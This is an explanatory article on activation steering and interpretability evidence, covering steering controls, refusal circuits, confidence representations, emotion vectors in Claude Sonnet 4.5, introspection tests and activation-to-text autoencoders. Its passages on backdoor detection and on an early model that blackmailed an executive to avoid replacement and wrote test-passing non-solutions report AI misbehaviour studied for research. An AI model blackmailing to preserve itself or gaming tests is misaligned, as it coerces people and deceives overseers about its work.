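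Maczan notes that Qwen still responded to the disclaimer direction as expected. Adding the vector did raise disclaimers from 40% to 70%, but subtracting it lowered them only to 30%, a smaller drop than the random vector caused. The subtraction result is therefore not evidence that the direction is special. Testing a single random vector also cannot show how much random vectors differ.

Maczan then removed the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. Without it, the models disclaimed less often, and adding the vector restored disclaimers to at least their rate with the template. Maczan concludes that the direction is closely related to the mechanism the template uses. That may be true, but restoring the rate of disclaimers is weak evidence for it.

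A control can also show that a direction has no special effect. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction from a probe that Anthropic had proposed for detecting backdoored models worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model would not know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

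### What a model says about risk and what it does

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) asked whether one direction would change both a model's risk-taking and its description of itself as a risk-taker. Controls were central to their design. They measured behaviour with two games, in which the model decides how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon, and measured self-description with two questionnaires. They built directions in nine ways for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

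For each measure, they compared each direction's effect with the effects of eight random directions per model, injected at the same layers and strengths. A direction passed if its effect was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average of the random directions, on the expected side. The table gives the median effects in standard deviations from that average.

| Source of the direction | Behaviour | Self-description |
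|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 on a personality questionnaire, 33.4 on a risk questionnaire |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions built from descriptions of people or personality profiles passed 31 of 40 tests of self-description and none of 40 tests of behaviour. Directions built from the model's own choices passed all 16 tests of behaviour. Without the behavioural tests, a researcher could easily have called the first kind "risk-taking" vectors. The name doesn't fit the second kind either, because a direction built from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other.

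Only the directions from instructions seemed to affect both what the models did and what they said. But one of those instructions, "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible", asks for a larger number as well as more risk. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for shortcuts of this kind, including wording, quantities and answer format, and removed them from the steering vectors. The instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, too little to pass, while the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%. Comparison with random directions could not have revealed this problem, because random vectors don't encode a request for larger numbers.

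Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that largely separate directions move self-description and behaviour. Removing the components that a vector shared with directions for the other measure left between 92% and 102% of its effect. This supports their conclusion for the vectors they built, but it doesn't show that the models lack a common representation of risk, since all nine methods may have missed it. Finding a vector that moves both measures wouldn't show that the models have such a representation either, because Hewitt's experiments suggest that gradient descent would find one whether or not the model has a shared concept.

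The researchers also added pairs of directions together. When both components pointed towards more risk or both towards less, behaviour and self-description moved the same way in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the component for self-description, the two moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so the same method can make a model's self-description more cautious while making its behaviour riskier. The contrast with Hewitt's second experiment suggests that addition often works for vectors that nobody has optimised to break it. However, this is an easy test of composition, because the researchers counted only the sign of each change and measured the two effects on separate prompts, whereas Olah's claim is about two concepts combined in the same text.

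### Which explanations each control excludes

A steering vector can beat one control and fail another, because each control targets a different alternative explanation.

| Control | Explanation it counts against | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of any length | Any edit at this site has the effect | The steering vector is simply longer |
| Random direction of equal length | Any disturbance of this size has the effect | Many meaningful directions have it |
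| Equal-length vector for an unrelated concept | Any meaningful direction has the effect | The examples contained a shortcut |
| Removal of known shortcuts | Those shortcuts produce the effect | Shortcuts that nobody listed |
| Several strengths, with both signs | The effect is an accident of one setting | The vector also changes something else |

A random direction is an easy control to beat, because most of its length may lie in directions that hardly affect the output. A vector for an unrelated concept is usually a harder test, and the past-tense function vector in Shih and colleagues' experiments failed it. Another option is to split the original prompts at random into two groups and rescale the difference between their average activations. The resulting vector reflects how real activations vary but should carry little of the concept.

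None of these controls answers Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that many different vectors can steer in the same way.

Comparing strengths also shows where the model breaks down. In Maczan's experiment, 54% of answers contained a disclaimer without steering. With the vector added, the share was 55% at strength 1, 77% at strength 2 and 65% at strength 3, where 15% of the outputs had become incoherent. At strength 6 the text was almost entirely broken and contained no disclaimers. These results are compatible with the idea that scaling the vector scales the intensity of the behaviour, but only over a short range. The strength of 2 used for the main results came from the same sweep.

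A curve for one behaviour can also mislead. If a researcher scored Hewitt's first vector only for negative sentiment, the score would be high at one strength and low at the other three. The researcher might conclude that the vector stops working at those three strengths, when it is steering the model towards other tasks. Detecting this requires scoring other behaviours at every strength. *SteeringControl* (2025), a later benchmark, tests secondary behaviours alongside the one researchers are trying to change.

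## Tracing steering through the model's own circuits

Controls that compare outputs can show that a steering vector is special, but not how it works. The best evidence that an edit acts on something the model uses natively comes from studies that follow the edit through the later layers, or that intervene on the same state in several ways and check whether the results agree.

### One direction for refusal, or several

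Researchers have studied steering more closely for refusal than for most behaviours. A 2024 paper reported a single refusal direction, but researchers have since argued that there are several.

*Refusal Steering* (2025) concludes that refusal in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model is spread over many dimensions and not concentrated in a single direction, because the entries of its steering vector shrink gradually from the largest to the smallest. This does not follow, because any vector is a single direction, however many non-zero entries it has. The number of non-zero entries depends on the choice of axes: rotating them can turn (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 0, 0, 0). To show that there are several directions, researchers have to find several that affect refusal separately.

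*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) gives a better reason for doubt. It studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Steering had less effect when the researchers kept the original reasoning than when they let the model write new reasoning under steering. The new reasoning also influenced the answer after steering stopped. In these models, refusal therefore depends on the written text as well as on the residual stream.

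### How to trace a steered response

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha traced the effect of refusal vectors through three chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They treated each model as a network of connections between attention heads, MLPs and the output, and looked for the connections that carry the effect.

1. Generate a response with steering, then run the same text through the model with and without the vector.
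2. Find each position where the steered and unsteered runs favour different next tokens, and measure the gap between the logits of those two tokens.
3. Score every connection from a component u to a later component v:

   score = (u's output with steering − its output without) · (average sensitivity of the gap to v's input)

4. Average the scores over positions and responses, and keep the highest-scoring connections that form complete paths from the steering layer to the output.

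If steering changes u's output by (2, 0), and the gap grows by 0.5 for each unit of the first number, the connection scores 1. The score is an approximation, so the researchers then tested the resulting circuit directly. They steered the model but held every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value, and calculated

faithfulness = (gap with the circuit only − unsteered gap) / (fully steered gap − unsteered gap)

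If the gap is −4 without steering, 6 with full steering and 4.5 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 8.5/10, or 85%. About a tenth of the connections were enough to reach 85%: 900 of 8,790 in Gemma 2 2B, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama 3.2 3B and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen 3 8B. The connections left out of the circuit had almost no effect by themselves.

In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues compared the difference-of-means vector with two vectors they trained, one to make example responses more probable and the other to favour one response over a contrasting one. The three vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42. But their circuits shared about 90% of their connections, relative to the smaller circuit, and a circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. Random circuits twice as large had a faithfulness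 below 10%.

This fits Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that vectors with different directions can have similar steering effects. It is weaker evidence that the circuit is specific to refusal, because the researchers didn't trace vectors for any other behaviour. A formality vector added at the same layer might act through many of the same connections.

### What the attention heads do with the vector

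An attention head computes how much to attend to each earlier token, then copies information from the tokens it attends to. Cheng and colleagues interfered with each step separately while steering the models to refuse harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmless requests that each model refused. Without steering, the models refused almost none.

| Change made during steering | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
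|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| Attention weights held at unsteered values | 97 | 86 | 93 |
| Copied information held at unsteered values | 43 | 1 | 51 |
| Vector subtracted from what the heads copy | 65 | 11 | 81 |
| Vector subtracted from what the MLPs read | 71 | 47 | 38 |

On average across these results and those for steering away from refusal, holding the attention weights fixed reduced the effect of steering by about 9 percentage points, while holding the copied information fixed reduced it by 64. Steering therefore works mainly by changing what the heads copy and what the MLPs read, and hardly at all by redirecting attention.

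Part of this result follows from the way the researchers steered. They added the same vector at every token, and a head's attention weights sum to 1. If aⱼ is the weight on token j and W is the matrix that the head applies to what it copies, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

Σ aⱼW(hⱼ + αv) = Σ aⱼWhⱼ + αWv

The last term is the same whichever tokens the head attends to. In the experiment, changes in attention also made little difference to the first term, a result that does not follow from the equation alone.

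Wv can also show what a head contributes. The researchers compared it with the vectors that the model uses to score each next token. In Gemma, one head promoted words related to "forbidden" for all three steering vectors. Some steering vectors gave no readable words themselves, even though their products with the heads' matrices did. But the researchers picked the displayed words by hand from each head's top 20, and the full lists are noisier. One head's list has "never" and "malignant" alongside "ciudad", Spanish for "city".

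### Whether ordinary refusal uses the same circuit

Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the model uses this circuit when it refuses a harmful request without steering. Their data include such refusals, but the score measures only what changes when the vector is added or subtracted. A component that steering doesn't affect therefore scores zero, even if the model needs it to refuse without steering. The method also leaves out every layer before the vector is added, where much of the model's recognition of harm may happen.

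The attention result gives a specific reason to expect ordinary refusal to work differently from steered refusal. In an ordinary request for a poison recipe, the danger signal may sit mainly at the word "poison". A head that puts 90% of its weight on that word would then receive much more of the signal than one that puts 10% there. A steering vector is present at every token, so heads receive it wherever they attend. Ordinary refusal could therefore depend heavily on where heads attend, even though steered refusal does not.

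To test whether the model uses the steering circuit when it refuses without steering, one could pair harmful requests with similar harmless ones and trace the difference between the two unsteered runs. If the circuit accounted for most of that difference, that would be much stronger evidence that it does. Until then, the tracing explains in more detail how the vector produces refusals, but doesn't establish that unsteered refusals use the same circuit.

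### Where a model keeps its confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* gives better evidence for native use. It studied how models rate their confidence in their own answers, mainly using Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contains a trivia question and the model's earlier answer, then a line break, instructions for choosing one of ten confidence levels, and finally "Confidence:". The model might compute its rating at the final colon, or it might assess the answer earlier and store the result.

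Editing the activation at the line break after the answer can distinguish these possibilities. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so this activation cannot reflect the rating instructions that follow. If the edits change the rating in the right direction, the model has already stored something relevant to the rating. The researchers made five kinds of edit and compared their effects at the line break and at the next token.

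| Edit | Line break | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract a confidence steering vector | Rating rises or falls | Little effect |
| Corrupt the answer, then restore one activation | 24.3% recovery of confidence | −1.4% |
| Replace the activation with an average | Partial disruption | No effect |
| Copy the activation from a question with a different rating | Rating moves towards the other question's | No such effect |
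| Stop the final colon attending to this token | About 21% of ratings change | About 10% |

The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for high and low ratings. For the restoration test, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which lowered the rating to the minimum, and then restored the original activation at a single position. For the copying test, they copied the whole state from one question to another. They also copied between questions with the same rating, as a baseline for the disruption that any foreign activation causes.

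The order of the layers also suggests that information moves from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. Edits at the line break worked best at around layers 21 to 26, while steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer had the most effect at layers 22 to 28, and blocking the colon from attending to the line break had the most effect at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the colon from attending directly to the question and answer had no more effect than the control.

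The next token is a useful control because the edits disturbed both positions by similar amounts. The paper describes all its edits as within the natural range, but its figures show that steering at strength 5 in layer 25 pushed activations at the line break slightly below it. Their cosine similarities with the originals were 0.992 to 0.994, while the natural range starts at 0.998. The control activations also fell just below their range, yet only the edits at the line break changed the rating. A general reaction to unnatural states would not explain that difference.

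These results support a native-use claim, which steering alone could not do. The copying test uses activations from ordinary runs, and the blocking test inserts no activation. Neither test trains a direction to produce a large effect, so the problem with DAS scores does not arise.

The blocking figures in the table come from a shortened prompt. In the full prompt, stopping the colon from attending to the line break had no detectable effect, but stopping every later token from attending to it changed 20% of ratings. The researchers think the tokens in between pass the information on. Blocking all access to the answer's last token changed 50% of ratings, and this fell to 20% when the line break alone could still attend to it. So the line break carries much of the information but probably not all of it.

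### Three methods applied to correctness

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a related variable, whether an answer is correct. They gave 11 models true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and trained probes to tell them apart. The probes had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.97. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, and guessing gives 0.5.

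They then used steering, concept erasure and DAS, and carefully distinguished what each method supports. In Qwen2-7B, steering along the probe's direction moved the error rate from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, compared with 56% without steering. This was a total change of 9.1 percentage points, while random directions and directions perpendicular to the probe's changed the rate by less than 1 point. The result supports a control claim about one direction but does not show how many dimensions the model uses.

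Concept erasure removes the part of an activation that a linear classifier could use to detect a concept. After erasure, AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models tested. Cho and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary for detecting correctness, but this conclusion is about the probe. Testing whether the model itself uses the direction would require erasing it while the model answers questions and checking whether the answers get worse. The erasure results do not include this test.

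Of the three methods, they used only DAS to limit the number of dimensions. They swapped subspaces of different sizes between correct and incorrect answers, aiming to flip the predicted correctness. The best size was between one and five dimensions in each of five models. This doesn't quite establish an upper limit, because AUC was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower with 32 dimensions, and a larger subspace can do worse simply because training has to fit more parameters to the same data.

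The direction also depended on the dataset. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 across three other datasets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they did worse than guessing, although a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were almost perpendicular (absolute cosine similarity 0.08). Training on several datasets together raised the average scores on the first three to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models. Even so, the TruthfulQA direction alone is a poor candidate for a general variable representing "this answer is correct".

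### Choosing where to steer from unsteered runs

Researchers usually choose a steering site by trying many and keeping the one that works best. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) instead look first for the components that carry the behaviour in the unsteered model. These components are mediators, the intermediate steps through which a cause has its effect. For example, if a request for verse leads a model to write verse, some attention heads must carry the difference between that request and a request for prose.

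The method starts with contrasting prompts and long responses to them, such as one response in verse and one in prose. It measures how strongly each component mediates the difference, then steers only the strongest mediators. In tests on refusal, sycophancy and writing style in three models, the method worked better than choosing attention heads with probes when the researchers steered only a few heads.

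This is relevant to native use because researchers measure mediation in the unsteered model and then use it to predict where steering will work. A successful prediction connects ordinary runs to steered ones, which a search for the best steering site does not. But the prediction is about where to intervene, not how the added vector works. A head may carry the difference between verse and prose in ordinary runs while a vector added there changes the style in some other way.

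*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) applies mediation analysis to the effect of steering. Steering a model towards high confidence might change how often it declines to answer by moving confidence from the "decline" option to the other options, or by changing how confident the model has to be before it answers. Both mechanisms produce the same change in behaviour, so the analysis measures a separate mediator for each.

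Researchers can also steer with a vector that the model already adds to its own residual stream. Shone and Dunlap found that neuron vectors steered about as well as trained ones. They describe an MLP neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, so researchers can see which ordinary inputs lead the model to add the vector, and how much of it. This partly answers the objection that a trained vector may be unnatural.

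Tracing a steering vector to a neuron doesn't show that steering with the vector reproduces the model's normal behaviour. The researcher may add more of the vector than the neuron ever does, or add it where the neuron would be inactive. The inputs that activate a neuron can also be a poor guide to its effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a Llama neuron that promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John.

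In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner similarly report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

### What ablation can and cannot add

Ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component, complements steering by testing whether the component is necessary for a behaviour. But ablation can fail to reveal what a component does if backup components take over its role.

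Suppose a main head contributes m = 1 to the score for refusing, and a backup head contributes 0.7 × (1 − m).

| Heads removed | Main | Backup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Main | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, the main head contributes 1 to the total and the backup head contributes nothing. When only the main head is removed, the backup contributes 0.7, so the total falls by just 0.3, and a researcher might conclude that the main head normally contributes less than a third. Removing both heads lowers the total by 1, which reveals the backup but doesn't show which head normally makes the contribution.

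In the confidence study, for example, researchers relying on ablation alone might have concluded that the line break played no part in the ratings given by Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Restoring or copying the activation at the line break changed the rating, as it had in Gemma, but ablating it by replacing it with an average had no more effect than the same edit at the control position. Using probes, the researchers found that the written reasoning also contained information about confidence, most of all at its end, so the model could probably still use that information after the ablation.

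Models seem to store facts redundantly in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so the computation may still be readable even though no single neuron is essential.

Steering vectors can be redundant too. When Cheng and colleagues set a random third of the entries in Gemma's difference-of-means vector to zero, the model still refused 99% of harmless requests. With a random 84% set to zero, it refused only 12.5%, but it refused 99.5% when they chose the 84% by the entries' estimated effects. Steering still worked without the random third, but this does not show that those entries had no influence.

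Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. Suppose one number in an activation is always close to 5, and later layers are adapted to that value. Setting it to zero may ruin every response, including refusals, even though the number has nothing to do with whether a request is harmful. Replacing it with its average avoids this problem, but averages can also be unrealistic. If a number is −1 half the time and 1 the other half, its average is 0, which the network never produces. Copying the number's value from another ordinary run avoids both problems, though the network may still never produce that value in combination with the rest of the activation.

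### Whether agreement between methods is independent

Agreement between several methods is persuasive when the methods could fail for different reasons. Suppose a test has a 90% chance of succeeding if a native-use claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. One success triples the odds in favour of the claim. Starting from even odds, five independent successes would raise the odds to 3⁵ = 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. But if one confound in the prompts would make all five tests succeed together, five successes provide no more evidence than one, and the probability is only 75%.

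The confidence study lies between these extremes. Its methods can mislead in different ways, so their agreement is good evidence about where the information is. A steering vector might activate a dormant pathway, but that cannot explain the results of blocking attention. Backup components can hide the effect of ablation, but they cannot make a copied activation move the rating in the right direction. The pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and on sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, though it was weaker in some tests.

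The agreement between the tests is weaker evidence about what the information is. Steering and copying both depend on the contrast between questions with high and low ratings. If the low-rated questions mostly concern obscure subjects, the line break might store how obscure the subject is, which the model later turns into a confidence rating, and all five tests could still give the same results. The researchers did exclude some other explanations. They matched questions and answers by length in the copying test, and they found that activations at the line break explained a further 38% of the variation in ratings beyond six measures of how probable the answer's tokens were. This second result is evidence against a simple readout of token probabilities, but it doesn't exclude obscurity as an explanation.

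Cho and colleagues got positive results on TruthfulQA with steering, erasure and DAS, but a probe trained on the same data failed on other datasets. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the causal effects transfer, so the evidence for those effects is limited to TruthfulQA. The three methods also test different things, so their results are not three confirmations of one claim.

For refusal, the steering methods that agree are less independent than they look. Cheng and colleagues built all three vectors from harmful and harmless prompts drawn from the same sources, and added the vectors at the same layer. They also generated some of the training responses for the two learned vectors by steering the model with the difference-of-means vector, so the learned vectors may have partly inherited its circuit. A vector built as in *ALTSTEER*, with harmful prompts on both sides of the contrast,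 would be a better comparison. If its circuit matched the others, the contrast between harmful and harmless content would be a much less likely explanation for the overlap.

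## Steering as evidence about commercial models

Much of the evidence on native use comes from models that anyone can download and edit. Usually only the developer can edit a commercial model's activations, and developers have begun to use steering to explain why their own models misbehave. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a frontier model, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They concluded that the model's representations of emotion concepts, such as desperation, influence how often it blackmails someone or cheats on a programming task. They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles that of an emotional person and depends on these representations, and they stress that the term does not imply that the model feels anything.

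### Building the emotion vectors

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is the average for its stories minus the average across all the emotions. This difference of means cancels out anything that all the stories have in common.

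The vectors still picked up some variation unrelated to emotion. To reduce it, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main directions that together explained half of the variation in those activations, and removed those directions from the vectors. For example, if neutral text varied only along the first of two coordinates, a vector of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The main findings also held for the original vectors. The researchers think some confounds from the stories probably remain.

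### What the vectors track in unsteered runs

To test whether vectors built from stories respond only to emotional words, the researchers changed one number in a prompt, the dose of the painkiller Tylenol that a user mentions taking. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the activation just before the model's reply moved further along the "afraid" vector and less far along the "calm" one. In a variant where the user feels great and asks for more, the "terrified" vector was still more active in later layers at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, so the vectors can respond to a danger that the user has not noticed.

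Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming text, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. They wrote prompts that called for a reply with a different emotion from the user's. The vectors' values at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to their values just before the reply (a correlation of 0.11), while the values just before the reply predicted the reply's emotion well (0.87). The researchers found no sign of an emotional state that persists in the activations, although the model can attend to earlier tokens.

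The blackmail test puts the model in the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. From the company's emails, the model learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, tracks the activation of the "desperate" vector during one run. Activation first rose as the model read the executive's pleading emails. It spiked when the model wrote that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails. In an impossible programming task, the vector's activation rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered a solution that would pass the tests without solving the task, and fell once the tests passed.

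These observations are associations, so they do not establish any of the three claims by themselves. They do show that the model's activations reach high values along this direction without steering. A native-use claim requires this, and it makes a dormant pathway less likely. But a sentence about having only seven minutes left expresses desperation, so activation along a vector that tracks the emotional content of text would rise there regardless of why the model chose blackmail.

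### What steering changed

The preference experiment connects the unsteered and steered runs most closely. The researchers wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between every pair, presented in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Without steering, activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

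They then added emotion vectors, each half as long as an average activation (a strength of 0.5), at the words describing half of the activities and left the rest unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if two activities started with equal scores, the model would choose the steered one about 77% of the time after a 212-point rise and 15% of the time after a 303-point fall.

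The researchers steered with 35 emotion vectors, and the effect of each closely followed its correlation with preferences in the unsteered runs (r = 0.85). This is better evidence than a single successful vector, because the correlations predicted both the direction and the relative size of the effects. The vectors also serve as controls for one another, since an arbitrary disturbance of the same size would not raise some scores and lower others in the predicted pattern.

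However, the 35 results are not independent. The vectors vary most along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, which accounts for 26% of their variation, so a single effect of pleasantness could explain much of the pattern. The model might also reject fraud because of its safety training, while adding pleasantness makes any option more attractive. Pleasantness would then predict both the unsteered correlations and the steering effects, even if the model never used it to make its ordinary choices. The experiment therefore supports the claim that steering can control the model's choices, and makes it more plausible that the model uses something like pleasantness when it isn't steered. It is weaker evidence about bliss or hostility in particular.

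The researchers tested blackmail on an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, which blackmailed in 22% of runs. Anthropic notes that the released model rarely does so. Steering towards desperation increased blackmail, and steering towards calm reduced it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026), a critique of the study, gives the rates as 72% when steering increased desperation and reduced calm, and 0% when it did the reverse. Steering towards desperation also increased cheating on impossible programming tasks, and steering towards calm reduced it.

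Moderate steering with the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which left it with nothing to threaten to reveal. Counting only blackmail would miss this second effect. Steering with "desperate" increased cheating, sometimes while the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. At least in those cases, the calm reasoning is evidence against the explanation that the model simply wrote desperate text and then continued in character. That explanation is otherwise plausible because the vector also makes words such as "urgent" more probable.

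The steering results support a control claim about this version of the model in these scenarios. Researchers could test a native-use claim by holding the "desperate" component at its usual level during an otherwise unsteered run. If the blackmail rate fell below 22%, the natural rise in desperation would be part of the cause. Adding calm is a weaker test because it may make the model more cautious in general, and subtracting a fixed amount of desperation can push the activation below its natural range. An abstraction claim would also require an algorithm that specifies how desperation combines with the threat of replacement and the opportunity for blackmail.

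*Gemotions*, an informal replication, found small effects in the same directions in the open model Gemma 4 31B. The model blackmailed in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with added desperation and 82% with added calm. The high starting rate leaves little room for an increase, and with 100 runs per condition, differences this small could easily arise by chance.

### Whether the vectors represent emotions

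Goldenberg and Gross accept that a system without a body or feelings could have emotions, but argue that Claude's emotion vectors do not do what emotions do. In their view, an emotion involves a flexible interpretation of a situation, and it changes attention, the speed of decisions and motivation for some time afterwards. They think the vectors are partly flexible because they respond to context. But each emotion has a single, consistent vector in Claude, whereas brain-imaging studies have found that the same emotion produces varied patterns of activity. Goldenberg and Gross think the vectors are better described as representations of what emotion words mean.

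The argument from consistency is weak because the method averages activations into one vector for each emotion, however much they vary. To find out whether Claude represents fear consistently, one would have to measure how much the activations for each of the 1,200 stories about fear differ from their average.

Goldenberg and Gross also argue that steering changes what the model produces without changing how it processes information, partly because the network's structure is fixed. But attention weights depend on activations, so an emotion vector could in principle narrow the model's attention to a threat. Researchers could test this by measuring attention with and without the vector, or by holding the attention weights fixed, as Cheng and colleagues did for refusal. They could also check whether a desperation vector makes the model reason for fewer tokens before it acts.

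Much of this disagreement is about the word "emotion". The control claim does not depend on that word, and Sofroniew and colleagues say that the mechanisms may differ greatly from human ones. But the name matters for prediction, because a reader who hears that the model was "desperate" might expect the state to last. The unsteered runs are evidence against that.

### Asking a model whether it notices the vector

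If a model could accurately report its internal states, researchers could ask it why it behaved as it did. Concept injection tests this ability. Researchers add the vector for a concept to the model's activations, tell the model that somebody may have planted a thought, and ask whether it detects one. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). In one example, Lindsey made a vector by subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. When Lindsey added this vector to Claude Opus 4.1's activations, the model reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting.

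At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Anthropic's released models never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it meets four conditions:

1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends causally on the state it describes.
3. The model does not infer the state from its own earlier output.
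4. The model represents the state as its own internal state before reporting it.

Injection is well suited to testing the second condition because the researcher knows which concept is present. Lindsey's evidence for the third is that the model reported a thought immediately, before its own words could have revealed the concept. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments offer only indirect evidence for the fourth.

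A model could also give the right answer without introspection. A vector for bread makes the word "bread" more probable, which is enough for the model to name the concept. The injection might separately make the model more likely to answer "yes". *Introspection or Entropy*, which used open-source replications, found that injection raised the score for "yes" even on unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. The 100 trials without injection do not rule this out, because nothing disturbed the model's activations in those trials.

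How to measure such a bias is disputed. Suppose an injection adds 3 to the log odds of "yes" on every question. This would raise a 0.1% probability of "yes" to only about 2%, but a 30% probability to about 90%. Comparing probabilities could therefore make a general bias look like a special sensitivity to the question about injected thoughts. A commenter mentioned a conflicting result for small models, and the reply recommends comparing changes in the scores rather than changes in probability.

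*Emergent Introspection Does Not Replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* found no cases in that model that met Lindsey's strict standard. When the injection was strong enough for the model to name the concept reliably, its output was already nonsense.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested whether models recognise an injection as an internal change in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). The models could not reliably distinguish edits to their activations from changes to their input. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect that something is unusual without identifying its source. A "yes" in Lindsey's experiment therefore need not mean that the model represents its own state. Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers given only the input did just as well, so success on that task does not require access to internal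 states.

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviews a year of this research and repeats existing experiments on many models. Models often deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AI systems, and these denials can hide a correct detection. Shiller finds the results messy and argues that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection, which weakens the case for real introspection. The review does not rule out introspection in the most capable commercial models, which outsiders cannot test in this way, but Shiller argues that researchers at the companies now need to show that their models differ from the open ones.

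Even a successful injection experiment is mainly evidence about an edited model. Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary use. The researcher puts an unrelated word, "bread", into the model's previous reply, and the model later calls it an accident. If the researcher also adds a bread vector to the activations before that reply, the model accepts the word as intended. Lindsey takes this to mean that the model checks its earlier activations to judge what it meant to write. But the injection might also make bread seem relevant to the conversation, as an earlier mention of baking would. Given the results of Singh and colleagues, comparing the injection with such a mention would be especially informative.

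### Translating activations into words

Instead of asking the model about its state, researchers can train a second model to describe it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first, V, turns an activation into a short text. The second, R, turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

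error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The trained pairs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. An explanation therefore has to carry information about the activation, but the training does not require its statements to be true, and many are false. For example, on a passage about Korean history, an explanation cited a historical source that the passage did not mention. Explanations were more reliable about general themes than about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were also more reliable.

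Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used the explanations to form hypotheses about Claude Opus 4.6, then tested those hypotheses with other methods. One was an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how features from a sparse autoencoder affect a particular output.

| What the model did | What the explanations suggested | What the other method found |
|---|---|---|
| Answered an English prompt in Russian | It represented the user as a native Russian speaker | Training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers |
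| Reported 491 when a rigged tool returned 492 | It had already worked out 491 | An attribution graph in which features for 91 outweighed those for 92 |
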